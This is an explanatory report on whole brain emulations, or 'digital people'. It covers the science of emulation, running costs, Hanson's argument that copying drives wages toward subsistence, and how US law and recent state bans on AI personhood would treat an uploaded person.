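# Rights and Legal Status of Digital People Who Must Work to Continue Existing

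## What is a digital person, and what does it cost to keep one running?

A digital person is a mind with human-like thought and experience that runs as software. The main example is the upload, or whole brain emulation. To make one, someone scans a particular human brain, then builds and runs a computer model of it that thinks and remembers as the scanned person did. The economist Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls such minds "ems" and describes in detail what an economy full of them might look like.

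Nobody has made a digital person yet. Philosophers and economists write about them because they would have the inner life of a human being but, like any computer program, would depend on hardware that somebody owns and power that somebody pays for. A person with a body who loses a job may go hungry but can survive for a while without income, whereas a digital person stops when the machine stops. If most digital people earn only about what it costs to run them, those who lose their jobs could be paused, slowed down or deleted. Lawyers would then have to reconsider who counts as a person, which work is voluntary, and how much civil rights can protect someone whose employer can switch them off.

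### From brain to program

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the technical steps in a 2008 roadmap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes them as scanning the brain, translating the scan into a working model, and finding computers able to run it. The scan destroys the brain. In the usual procedure, described in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), technicians preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

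To simulate a brain from its connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections, modellers have to add equations for how each neuron combines its inputs and fires, how strong each connection is, and how it changes with learning. The brain images used to make the map leave out much of this information, but recordings of activity in the living brain can supply some of it. The simulation then needs hardware with enough speed and memory to run it.

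A program can talk like a person without being an upload of that person. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the causal processes inside it, at some chosen level of detail. A "simulation" only has to match the outputs. Their example is a large language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

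Behaviour is a poor test of whether a program is an emulation of a person or a good imitation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) joined the connectome of a worm to a model of a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The fly walked very realistically, but the team called the result "biologically meaningless". A court would face a harder version of the same problem with a talking program. It could not tell an emulation from an imitation by conversation alone, and would need to know how the program was built.

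As of 2026, researchers have only partly emulated insect brains. In September the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced a map of 166,700 neurons, the largest whole-brain connectome so far, which took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. The startup Eon Systems claims to have connected an emulated fly brain to a simulated body, but according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, its brain model rests on a 2024 paper, and the company had not released the link to the body. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", because the 2024 model gives every neuron the same parameters and scales every connection by a single constant that its makers found by trial and error. For mice, SciTechDaily's *Scientists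 Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the cortex with nearly ten million neurons, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Yet the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone had densely mapped by 2025 was a cubic millimetre, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, and in a human sample of about the same size, people had fully checked only 104 of some 16,000 neurons. No one had simultaneously recorded more than 90 per cent of the individual neurons in any animal's brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) considers emulations of animals with under a million neurons possible within the decade. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates "likely a few decades", and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a similar estimate, partly because the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has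 dropped from billions of dollars to about $100 million. No human has been uploaded, so every claim about the rights of uploads is conditional on someone managing it.

### Would there be anyone there?

The discussion also has to assume that a faithful emulation would be conscious and have the moral status of a human, since engineering cannot establish either claim. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative theses, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) base this assumption on substrate independence, the view that the right computations give rise to experience whether neurons or silicon chips carry them out. They think it follows that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and that waking up as one could count as survival, much as waking from a coma does.

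The main reason for doubt is that a model of a process is usually not the process itself. John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. If he is right about uploads, deleting one destroys valuable property but hurts no one, and most questions about their labour and rights no longer arise.

Someone who accepts that a digital person is conscious might still rank it below a human who was born, because it is a machine or a copy. Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles that reject this ranking. Their principle of substrate non-discrimination gives two beings the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of, as when an upload runs on silicon. Their principle of ontogeny non-discrimination gives them the same status if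 they differ only in how they came into existence, as when one was born and the other was copied from a file.

Both principles are conditional, so a follower of Searle can accept them and still reject every upload's claim, since on Searle's view the upload and the human do not share the same experience. Bostrom and Shulman also allow for possible exceptions. Mary Ann Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, as with babies and pets, so an upload with a living family might have a higher status than a copy running among strangers. Shelly Kagan thinks that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that produced the human came close to producing typical human faculties. By that reasoning, an upload damaged during scanning might keep a status that its present abilities would not justify.

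Equal status does not require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a state might limit the political power of copies that someone had mass-produced illegally, or might write different rules on reproduction for beings who can multiply so quickly. They most want the principles to prevent a caste of minds whom everyone may mistreat because they are machines, which leaves most of the civil code undecided.

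### The price of a year

The running cost is the price of the hardware, energy and upkeep needed to run a digital person at a given speed for a given time. The host is whoever owns or operates the hardware, and may also be the employer. A subsistence wage covers the running cost and little more.

Nobody knows what it would cost to run an upload. For the arithmetic, this report assumes $10 a year at human speed. The figure is invented, but a low figure is consistent with *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), which predicts that hardware for a digital mind will become far cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body. At present prices, the cost would be far higher. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes,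 or all the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 Blackwell Ultra processors, which were among the largest available in 2025.

Hanson claims that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed. Shulman and Bostrom cite him for a slightly weaker version, in which the cost rises almost in line with speed up to well above the human level, and they expect it to climb more steeply as hardware nears its limits. The reasoning is easiest to see from the brain's parallel structure. To run a brain twice as fast, a host spreads its neurons over about twice as many processors. To run it at half speed, the host lets two people take turns on the same ones. With $10 as the starting point, strict proportion gives these figures:

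| Speed, relative to a human | Running cost per calendar year | Experience per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | storage only | none |
| One millionth | a thousandth of a cent | about 32 seconds |
| One thousandth | 1 cent | about 9 hours |
| Human speed | $10 | 1 year |
| 1,000 times | $10,000 | 1,000 years |
| 1,000,000 times | $10 million | 1 million years |

A year of experience costs $10 at every speed, so a digital person can't get more experience for the same money by running slower. Running slower does spread the cost over more calendar time, which helps someone whose money arrives slowly. A rich digital person can run faster and have centuries of experience within a few decades.

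The table is probably too optimistic about the cost of running slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than raw processing power does. A person running at a thousandth of human speed still needs storage for a whole brain state, and two people who share a processor need storage for two. Slow running therefore stays cheap only if the host can move each state to cheap storage between turns, and at some very low speed storage becomes almost the entire cost.

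### What a host can do to software

A host can copy a digital person by loading their saved state onto a second, blank machine. The copy has every memory up to the moment of the save and its own experiences afterwards. Running both costs $20 a year instead of $10, but nobody has to raise or train the copy, which is why wages might fall towards the running cost. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or a further instance of the old one. Copying also makes a new crime possible, because someone who steals a saved state can secretly run a copy without the consent of the person copied. Bostrom and Shulman compare such piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking.

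Pausing stops the person but keeps the saved state, so the only remaining cost is storage. Hanson thinks that ems could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes, even on wages near subsistence, so he must expect a saved state to cost very little compared with running. Restoring the person means starting the saved state again, at full running cost. The person loses whatever happened after the last save, which on Hanson's schedule would be at most five subjective minutes. If no one pays for the restart, the saved state can stay in storage.

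In Hanson's account, ems too set in their ways to compete with younger ones retire by running slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, a retiree costs a cent a year to run and experiences a calendar century as about five weeks. The weakness of this plan is that much can happen in a century, and Hanson expects the instability of the surrounding civilisation to limit a slow retiree's life.

A digital person can also move to another machine, perhaps because a different host charges less. The old host sends a copy and then erases the instance it was running. Bostrom and Shulman hold that such a move can satisfy the person's interest in survival and, if the person consents, need not be wrong. The move costs the price of the transfer plus a short overlap on two machines. Unlike a tenant, though, a digital person can't leave unless the current host sends the file.

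Deletion destroys the running instance and every saved state from which anyone could restart it. The person then costs nothing to keep, and the hardware is free for someone else. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a host could immediately use it to run a copy of a newer and more productive mind, and they see economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds frequently. Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies that end after a short task, and he thinks they would regard this less as dying than as choosing not to remember. Some of those endings would not be deletion, since the saved state from which the copy came would survive. For a host who only wants to cut costs, deleting someone instead of pausing them saves only the price of storage. If storage is as cheap as Hanson supposes, that saving is a weak reason to delete anyone.

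### Having a right and being able to use it

A moral right is a claim that others ought to respect regardless of what the law says. A legal right is a claim that courts will enforce, and only a legal person can hold one. A legal person is a being or organization that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties and does not class as property. Enslaved people in the United States had a moral right to freedom long before they had a legal one. Similarly, an upload that the law classed as property could earn a lot of money for its owner while owning nothing itself.

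Having a right does not give someone the means to use it, and digital people are worse placed here than poor humans. A human who cannot afford a lawyer can still speak, march and vote, but a digital person who cannot find $10 has no running time in which to do so. Parliament could class deletion as murder and give every upload the vote, yet an upload with no money might still spend the next hundred years paused, keeping all its rights but unable to use them. The same problem arises with the right to refuse work. An international convention of 1930 defines forced labour as work exacted under the menace of a penalty and not offered voluntarily. A law against forced labour may entitle a digital person to turn down a job, but that person needs money to keep running afterwards. An endowment, meaning money or hardware set aside at a digital person's creation to cover the running cost whether or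 not that person works, would meet this need. Without an endowment or other support, the person has to earn the $10 by working.

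## Would a digital person's wages exceed the cost of running?

If Robin Hanson is right, a digital person's wages would probably exceed the cost of running by very little. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) considers an upload who practises contract law. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. The copy would have her skills but not her job, spouse or possessions. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living, which means that its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would have to cover some minimum standard of living. If contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, she might even agree to a copy that starts in debt, because it could repay the price of its hardware out of its wages.

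Each copy of an uploaded lawyer adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage slightly. She still has reason to agree to another copy as long as the wage is above the minimum she would accept, so the copying continues until the wage falls to that minimum. Uploads who demand more lose their jobs even though the profession has grown, and a large share of its members are now copies of whoever would work for the least.

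Thomas Malthus made a similar prediction about humans in 1798, arguing that wages fall to near subsistence where population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, who dislikes much of Hanson's work on this subject, writes on Econlib that the model has been a "colossal failure" for biological humans but should fit minds that anyone can copy like software. The difference is speed. Parents need some twenty years to produce a trained worker, and output has grown faster than the population for the last few centuries. A copied lawyer can start work at once, so the number of lawyers can grow as fast as factories make hardware and investors lend the money to buy it.

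### Adding up the wage

In 1994 the floor under wages was whatever income the least demanding upload would accept. By the time of *The Age of Em*, Hanson had put it close to the price of hardware. He gave the formula in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, and it has three parts:

wage = running cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job

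Suppose a digital person costs $10 a year to run, and training one excellent accountant costs $2 million. If a million copies of her each work for one year, training adds $2 to the cost of each copy. The wage is then $12 plus the extra payoff needed to attract a rival, or about $12 if a few cents are enough. If each copy worked for ten years, training would add only 20 cents a year.

The accountant's wage exceeds her running cost by a fifth, but she keeps only the few cents left at the end of the formula. Ten dollars go to the host and $2 to whoever paid for the training. A copy who owes money for her own creation has to pay that back too.

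Lawyers are paid more than janitors today partly because few people can do a lawyer's work. In a passage of his book that Caplan quotes, Hanson argues that copying would make the ablest ems as plentiful as any others, so talent would earn nothing extra. Wages would differ only because of training costs, and employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

It is less clear how close wages would come to the running cost, and this margin is the most important number in the argument for someone who stops when the money runs out. In the summary of his book, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs, which would allow up to $40 in the example. A reviewer at Bayesian Investor asks whether ems would earn 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent, thinks that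 Hanson hints at the higher figure, and worries that short versions of the book will obscure the difference. The formula doesn't determine the margin, since the extra payoff could be one cent or $28.

The wage could also fall below $10 without cheaper software, because the $10 pays for a whole year of running, including sleep and leisure. Hanson told io9 that a copy who works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour of work as an em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps for one night. The host saves her rested state, starts a copy from it, deletes the copy when it gets tired, and starts another.

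A series of short-lived copies could do an accountant's eight hours of work a day for $3.33 a year in running costs. If competition from them pushed the wage down to that level, a digital accountant who also wants to sleep, rest and continue existing from year to year would earn a third of what she needs. She would avoid this competition only in work that depends on remembering previous days. A good deal of work may be of this kind, since Hanson concedes that short-lived copies give up the chance to learn from their tasks, but he still expects them to do most work.

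### If copying, consent or hardware is limited

The argument assumes unrestricted copying, enough willing people and plentiful hardware. Of these, limiting copying would raise wages the most. Suppose the law allowed only 100,000 accountants and employers would pay $500 a year for the last one hired. Running and training would cost $30 per copy, but the limit would prevent further copies from undercutting the $500 wage. The other $470 would go to the accountant or to whoever held the permission to copy her. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could keep wages up this way, though he doubts governments could manage the surveillance.

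A family of copies might also limit its own numbers to keep its wages high. Hanson suggested in 1994 that families could sell their labour as firms sell software, well above the cost of one more copy, until someone trained a rival. If training a rival costs $2 million, then in a trade with a million jobs the rival can recover that by charging $2 per job above running costs, so the family can't charge much more than $12. In a trade with ten jobs, the rival would have to charge an extra $200,000 per job, so an established family could charge almost that much.

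Widespread refusal to be copied would make little difference to wages, because copies of the few capable people who agreed could fill every job, provided there were too many of these people to collude to keep wages high. Hanson acknowledges that few productive people today would work for subsistence wages, and that wages would stop falling sooner if values stayed as they are. But he expects values to change, because investors would seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values" as the most likely to repay a loan, and copies of these people would soon make up most of the population.

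In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, Caplan asks why most ems would not be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He means this as an objection to Hanson, who often predicts ems' behavior from that of ordinary people. But a workforce of such copies would make low wages more likely, since they would be the least likely to demand higher pay.

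Scarce hardware raises wages, but it raises rent as well. Suppose there are machines for only half a million accountants, which brings the training cost to $4 each, and that employers would pay $50 a year. Anyone with a job offer at $50 can afford to bid up to $46 for a machine. Competition among the many possible copies pushes the rent close to that, so the accountant ends up with the same few cents while the machine's owner collects $36 more than before. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, describes such an auction, in which ems would bid their full earnings for computing time because they prefer that to death, and only the most productive would win.

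Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so. Caplan answers that zoning and limits on natural resources and good locations would slow it, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. He may well be right about growth, but that offers digital workers limited comfort, because bottlenecks in land or hardware enrich the people who own them. The two economists agree about wages. After a conversation with Hanson, Caplan reported on Econlib that intelligent machines "will only earn their subsistence", while humans would continue to consume far more than that.

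### Who escapes, and why the rest can't simply save

People who own capital do not have to depend on wages. In Hanson's account, humans who hold shares, land or patents when the first ems arrive grow rich while their wages collapse, and in 1994 he advised his readers to shift some of their wealth from their ability to work into other assets. An upload who owns hardware or arrives with money is in the same position.

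Early uploads also have the advantage of more experience and a known record. If scanning a brain costs much more than copying an upload, Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost all the jobs. The copies would still earn $12, and the original would get rich only if she had kept a claim on their earnings.

A skill protects a digital person's wages if copying can't make it plentiful. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, expects services to stay scarce where buyers value having a human involved. He is thinking of biological humans. An audience might accept a digital dancer as human enough, but a million copies could dance the same part, so she would need admirers who wanted her rather than a copy.

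Everyone else would have to save from the margin between their wages and their costs. Poor ems need not be cold or hungry, since Hanson expects splendid virtual surroundings to cost little compared with running a brain, but they would lack spare money. The table shows what a person running at human speed could buy with different margins, assuming a running cost of $10, savings that earn 1 per cent a year after inflation, and training and debts already paid off.

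| Margin the worker keeps | Saved in a year | Time without work that this covers | Years of saving until interest pays the running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10 cents | under 4 days | about 460 |
| 50 per cent | $5 | 6 months | about 110 |
| 300 per cent | $30 | 3 years | about 29 |

An em earning the lowest margin has no realistic chance of saving enough to retire and keep running at full speed, because Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete within a few centuries of experience. At the highest margin, saving enough is about as hard as it is for a prudent human today.

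Competition pushes people towards the top row of the table. A copy who wants to save has to ask for higher wages, so she loses the job to a copy who doesn't. Hanson also expects selection to favour families of copies that invest wherever returns are highest, including in new copies. A family that spends its surplus on keeping its old members running will grow more slowly than one that buys hardware for members in their prime.

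Running slowly could let a digital person retire, and it is a good option if the arithmetic holds. Running at a thousandth of human speed would cost a cent a year, which the interest on a single dollar would cover. Someone who saved only 10 cents a year could have that dollar in under ten years. Slate Star Codex describes a grimmer scheme, in which thousands of copies pool their savings and all but one, chosen at random, disappear. A thousand copies with a dollar each could keep one of them running at full speed, but the same money would let all thousand retire at the slower speed. Slow retirement still depends on cheap storage and a stable civilisation.

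Interest rates matter most here. Hanson suggests that a typical office em might run a thousand times faster than a human. If the economy doubled every month and savings grew with it, this worker would experience 83 years before her money doubled, a return of about 0.8 per cent a year. At human speed, the same savings would grow about four-thousandfold in a year, turning ten cents into about $400. Under Hanson's growth forecast, any digital person who could save a little and slow down would soon be safe, but under Caplan's, most would be stuck with something like the figures in the table.

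### When other software does the job for less

So far the wage has covered at least the cost of running whoever does the work, but this holds only while employers need a digital person to do it. Suppose a program can do, for $4, everything a digital accountant could do in a year of running without rest. No employer will then pay her more than $4 for that work, which is $6 less than the $10 it costs to run her. Working harder can't help, since the $4 already assumes that she never stops. Running at half speed cuts her costs to $5 a year and her earnings to $2, so she still loses $6 for every year she experiences.

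She probably has a comparative advantage in some task, meaning that she is less far behind the software at that task than at others. This gives her a reason to expect some wage, but not $10. The host can rent her machine to someone who will pay the full price.

Shulman and Bostrom raise the same problem for "obsolete digital minds". They expect people to keep making new minds until a new mind earns only enough to cover its cost, and they warn that humans and older digital minds may not be able to survive on that wage. If a new edition of the accountant does twice as much on the same hardware and earns $12, the old edition's work is worth $6. She could retrain for another trade, but that might cost the same $2 million that was worth spending to train a million copies, and nobody will lend that much to train one.

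Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about human workers, where AGI means AI able to do the full range of human work. In the short term, AI workers may multiply faster than the buildings and machines they use, which pushes wages down, although better technology could offset the fall. In the long run, land and energy become the limiting resources, and the article finds it highly plausible that human wages would drop below subsistence. Digital people could live on lower wages because they need far less than humans do, but they still need computing hardware and power, which the AI systems that took their jobs would also be using.

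The best reason to expect a delay comes from the economist Charles Jones. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, models production as a chain of interdependent tasks, in which those not yet automated are weak links that hold back the rest. While such tasks remain, digital people who can do them can sell their labor. Copying would still bring their wage down to around $12, but software could not push it lower. Jones thinks that the weak links will slow the effects of AI without preventing them, and that machines may eventually do nearly everything.

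### Which comes first

Hanson's wage argument therefore depends on uploads arriving before human-level AI, as he has always said. In his 1994 essay, he supposes that AI is hard, and the era of uploads ends when human-level AI becomes available at a competitive price. In his book, other AI is less than halfway to human abilities when uploads appear. His evidence for slow AI progress came from conversations with experienced AI researchers, who typically told him that their subfields had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries.

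That estimate looks less plausible now. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports forecasts by two researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50 per cent. Two forecasts are not proof, and Jones considers it far from certain that machines will do every human task within the next few decades. Still, human brain emulation is probably decades away, so other AI now looks more likely to come first.

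Hanson has not abandoned the scenario and was still giving talks on the book in 2026. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated answer to a magazine written when GPT-3 was news, he put human-level AI at around 2150 and thought emulation "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. In his fullest reply, an older post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that software outcompetes human brains largely because it runs on hardware that keeps improving, and that ems would run on the same hardware, making them cheap enough to take back many jobs that humans had lost. He also thinks that brains integrate their knowledge in ways that modular software would need unrealistically large investments to match. Even if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income, he says, his scenario would remain a useful guide, and he put the chance of that at 80 per cent.

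The reply works if automation is partial, because ems can earn a living from the tasks that brains do better than software. It is much weaker if software is cheaper at everything. Hanson sets that case aside because he thinks it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to invent such a system suddenly. But many teams could also develop it gradually, and the digital accountant would fall just as far short of her $10.

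If other AI comes first and does the work for less, the crowd of underpaid copies may never exist, because no investor would lend money to create a worker who couldn't repay it. A reader commenting on Econlib (2016) doubted that emulating brains could ever make economic sense, because an emulated brain would first demand to be treated like any other human. People might still upload themselves to escape death, or upload a dying parent. These uploads would find no demand for their labour and would have to live on whatever money they brought with them.

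## Would the law treat an uploaded person as a person?

Current law would probably not treat an uploaded person as a person. Lawyers recognise two kinds of person. A natural person is a human being, who counts as a person automatically from birth. An artificial person is a body such as a company or a city, which can own property, make contracts and go to court because a government has allowed it to. An upload has no living human body, so it is hard to class as a natural person, and it has no charter or registration that would make it an artificial one. It might therefore be classed as property, as most things that are not persons are.

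The textbook definition of a legal person, as a holder of rights and duties, is broad enough to include an upload. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces it to a 1909 book by the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who thought that having either was enough. Various legal systems have treated gods, ships and rivers as persons on this basis. But the definition is little help to an upload seeking its first right, because it covers only those who already have rights or duties. Martin, in *Three Prong Bundle Theory*, complains that American courts have often reasoned in a circle, inferring that something is a person because it can sue, when only persons can sue.

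Martin would have courts ask whether the claimant could come to understand a right and freely choose to exercise it, whether it can have duties, and whether anyone could impose consequences on it for breaking them. An upload of a competent adult should easily pass the test of understanding. Even a paused upload might, because Martin counts a capacity as present if some possible and lawful series of steps would produce it, and restarting the file is such a step. His legal authority for the test is weaker. He takes it from *Cruzan*, a US Supreme Court case about a woman on life support, in which the Court observed that an incompetent patient can't make an informed choice to exercise a right. But the dispute was over who could refuse treatment for her, and nobody doubted that she was a person.

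The legal scholar Visa Kurki's theory fits uploads better. As Liebman explains it, Kurki treats personhood as a bundle of separate "incidents". Some are protections, such as the right to life, the ability to own things and freedom from being owned. Others are powers and burdens, such as making contracts and answering for crimes. A person doesn't need every incident. An infant, for example, can own a house but can't sign a contract. A legal system can also impose the burdens without granting the protections. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" whom the government could punish for stealing mail, although she remained her owner's property. An upload could likewise be held responsible for crimes such as tax fraud while being unable to own anything.

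### A citizen is scanned

Suppose that Ruth, an accountant in Salt Lake City with $100,000 in savings, hires a company to scan her brain and run the upload. The scan destroys her brain by cutting it into slices. Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Determination of Death Act, under which a person is dead after the "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain". A doctor therefore signs Ruth's death certificate. Her lawyer might object that the functions haven't ceased, since a computer now performs them, but the Act concerns the brain itself.

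That signature ends Ruth's legal existence. Her marriage is over and her licence to practise lapses. Her executor pays her debts and gives what remains to her son. The upload remembers earning the money but can't inherit it, because a bequest has to go to someone who can own it. The upload also has no clear claim to citizenship. The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to persons "born or naturalized in the United States", so the upload would have to prove that she is the Ruth who was born there.

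At the invented price of $10 a year, Ruth's savings would have kept her running at human speed for ten thousand years. Now they belong to her son, and the company tells her that it will pause her unless she prepares tax returns. She has to work to continue existing only because of the death certificate, since her skills and running cost would be the same if the law had let her keep the money. Because she can't own wages either, the company may keep everything she earns above the $10.

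Careful planning would have helped a little. Ruth could have paid the company in advance, but only her executor could sue if it broke the agreement, and an executor answers to the heirs. She could also have tried a trust, since Americans can already leave money in trust for a pet and a court might allow the same for an upload. At 1 per cent interest, $1,000 would cover the running cost indefinitely. But the upload would still depend on a trustee she could not sue.

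### Who owns the file?

The host owns its machines as ordinary property. The legal status of the saved state is less clear, because none of the laws that govern information were written for a file that can object to how it is treated.

Copyright protects original expression by a human author. A brain scan is closer to a record of facts, and in 1991 the US Supreme Court refused copyright to telephone directory listings because collecting facts is not authorship. By that reasoning, nobody would hold copyright in the connections between Ruth's neurons. A firm could still hold copyright in the program that runs them, and Ruth would need that firm's permission to exist. Rothblatt (2015), in *Human Rights for Cyberconscious Beings*, wonders whether conscious software might gain some protection as a unique work of art, but under copyright that protection would belong to the artist. Copyright could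 also cost uploads their income. In 2025 a federal appeals court held, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that an AI cannot be the author of a work. If judges applied that ruling to uploads, a novelist who wrote another book after her scan would have no copyright in it.

Trade secret law would suit an employer much better. It covers information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided that the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The saved state of an accountant whose training cost $2 million fits that description well. If she sent herself to a cheaper host, her original host could then treat her departure as theft of a trade secret.

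Data protection looks more promising, since its purpose is to protect individuals. Kauppi (2021), in *The Use of “Uploaded Mind” Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent*, finds that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is the only law in Finland that directly regulates an uploaded mind. Finnish law otherwise treats the upload as a tool, which a living person could use to make any contract that doesn't need a physical document, physical signature or witnesses. But the Regulation doesn't cover the data of the dead, so Ruth would lose its protection on the day the scan killed her. If a gentler method left the original Ruth alive, the data would be hers, and she might be able to demand the deletion of her own copy, because the Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances.

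In practice, the contract Ruth signed before the scan may settle most of this, perhaps through a clause waiving any later claim to personhood.

### Two people called Ruth

If a court decided that the upload is Ruth, she would keep her savings and her citizenship. But if the host then started a second copy from the same saved state, both would remember Ruth's childhood, and any argument that one of them is Ruth would apply equally to the other. They couldn't both own all the money in her bank account. Her mortgage lender would want to collect from whichever copy had money, and it would be unclear whether her husband was married to both.

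Dividing Ruth's property equally among her copies would let a host impoverish her by making more of them. At 1 per cent interest, $100,000 earns $1,000 a year, enough to run a hundred copies forever at $10 a year each. A thousand copies would each receive $1 a year and have to earn the other $9. The law could reserve the money for copies that Ruth had authorised, but a hidden copy would then get nothing, although she didn't ask to exist and costs as much to run as the others.

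The futurist writer Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, considers how an original and an upload might live side by side. One option is to pause the upload until the original dies, so that only one is ever active. Another is to treat the upload as an adolescent for three to five years, with the original signing for most decisions, and as a separate adult after that. Muzyka acknowledges a problem with the second option, which is that a child scanned at five would be ten when the copy came of age. He also warns that keeping the upload subordinate until the original's death would give it a motive to murder the original.

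His remaining model treats the upload from the start as an adult descendant, with the same surname but a different first name, who shares none of the original's copyrights or seats on company boards. This is the tidiest answer for banks and courts, and it would work for any number of copies. It also has the worst consequences for an upload who has to pay for her own running. Unlike a human child, whose parents must support it for years, she starts with full responsibility for herself and no money, so she has to find $10 at once.

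### Laws that deny personhood to AI

American legislators have begun to rule out legal personhood for machines, mostly without uploads in mind. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine state legislatures have introduced or enacted laws declaring that AI cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho was the first, in 2022. According to Liebman, the Idaho law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of an orangutan with legal personhood and of a planned Texas brothel whose robots would get workers' rights. She had to rewrite her first draft because it denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which could have included humans and companies.

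The resulting law, still in force in Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2026), provides that artificial intelligence and inanimate objects, among other things, "shall not be granted personhood". It doesn't define artificial intelligence. Ruth could argue that she isn't asking Idaho to grant her anything, because she became a person at birth and never stopped being one. That argument works only if the court accepts that she survived the scan. A copy made while the original was alive would need a new grant of personhood, and would be denied it if the court classed her as AI.

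Utah's 2024 law is stricter. Courts, agencies and the legislature may neither grant legal personhood to AI "nor recognize legal personhood in" it, so Ruth couldn't avoid the ban by arguing that she was already a legal person before her upload. Her lawyer would have to show that she falls outside the list of excluded things. The list ends with "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being", and Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. An upload has no cells or DNA, so she probably belongs to no species, but for the same reason she belongs to no taxonomic domain, and this last category doesn't cover her. The list also excludes any "inanimate object", but that term fits her hardware better than it fits someone who can argue her case before a judge.

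The answer then depends on the meaning of "artificial intelligence", which Utah also leaves undefined. Ruth's intelligence developed in a human brain, and only the machinery is artificial. A court would probably class her as AI anyway, because she is software and because the bill's sponsor told senators that it identified personhood with being human, "and that's it". Still, legislators were worried about rivers and cows, which, unlike Ruth, were never human. One senator asked how anyone could give a cow a driver's license. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, challenged the law in January 2025. A judge dismissed the case that May without ruling on its merits, and the ban remains in Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2026).

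An Ohio General Assembly bill, *H. B. No. 469*, defines AI in a way that would almost certainly cover an upload. The definition includes any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs by algorithms, rules or "other computational methods". Ruth would have difficulty arguing that she is an emulation and doesn't simulate anything, since a faithful emulation can also do whatever a simulation does. The bill also declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes", so no evidence about her experience could help her.

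The rest of the Ohio bill would deny a digital worker much of what she would most need. She couldn't own property or hold a bank account, and whatever she earned would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating her. The bill defines an "owner" as anyone who controls or operates the system, so a host would become her owner by running her. The host would also have a duty to keep her under control if her work could affect other people's property, as an accountant's does. The sponsor describes a narrower aim in News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, saying he wants courts to hold the human responsible and not "some machine that somebody hid behind". The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page showed the bill still in committee in April 2026, and The Regulatory Review listed it as pending in June.

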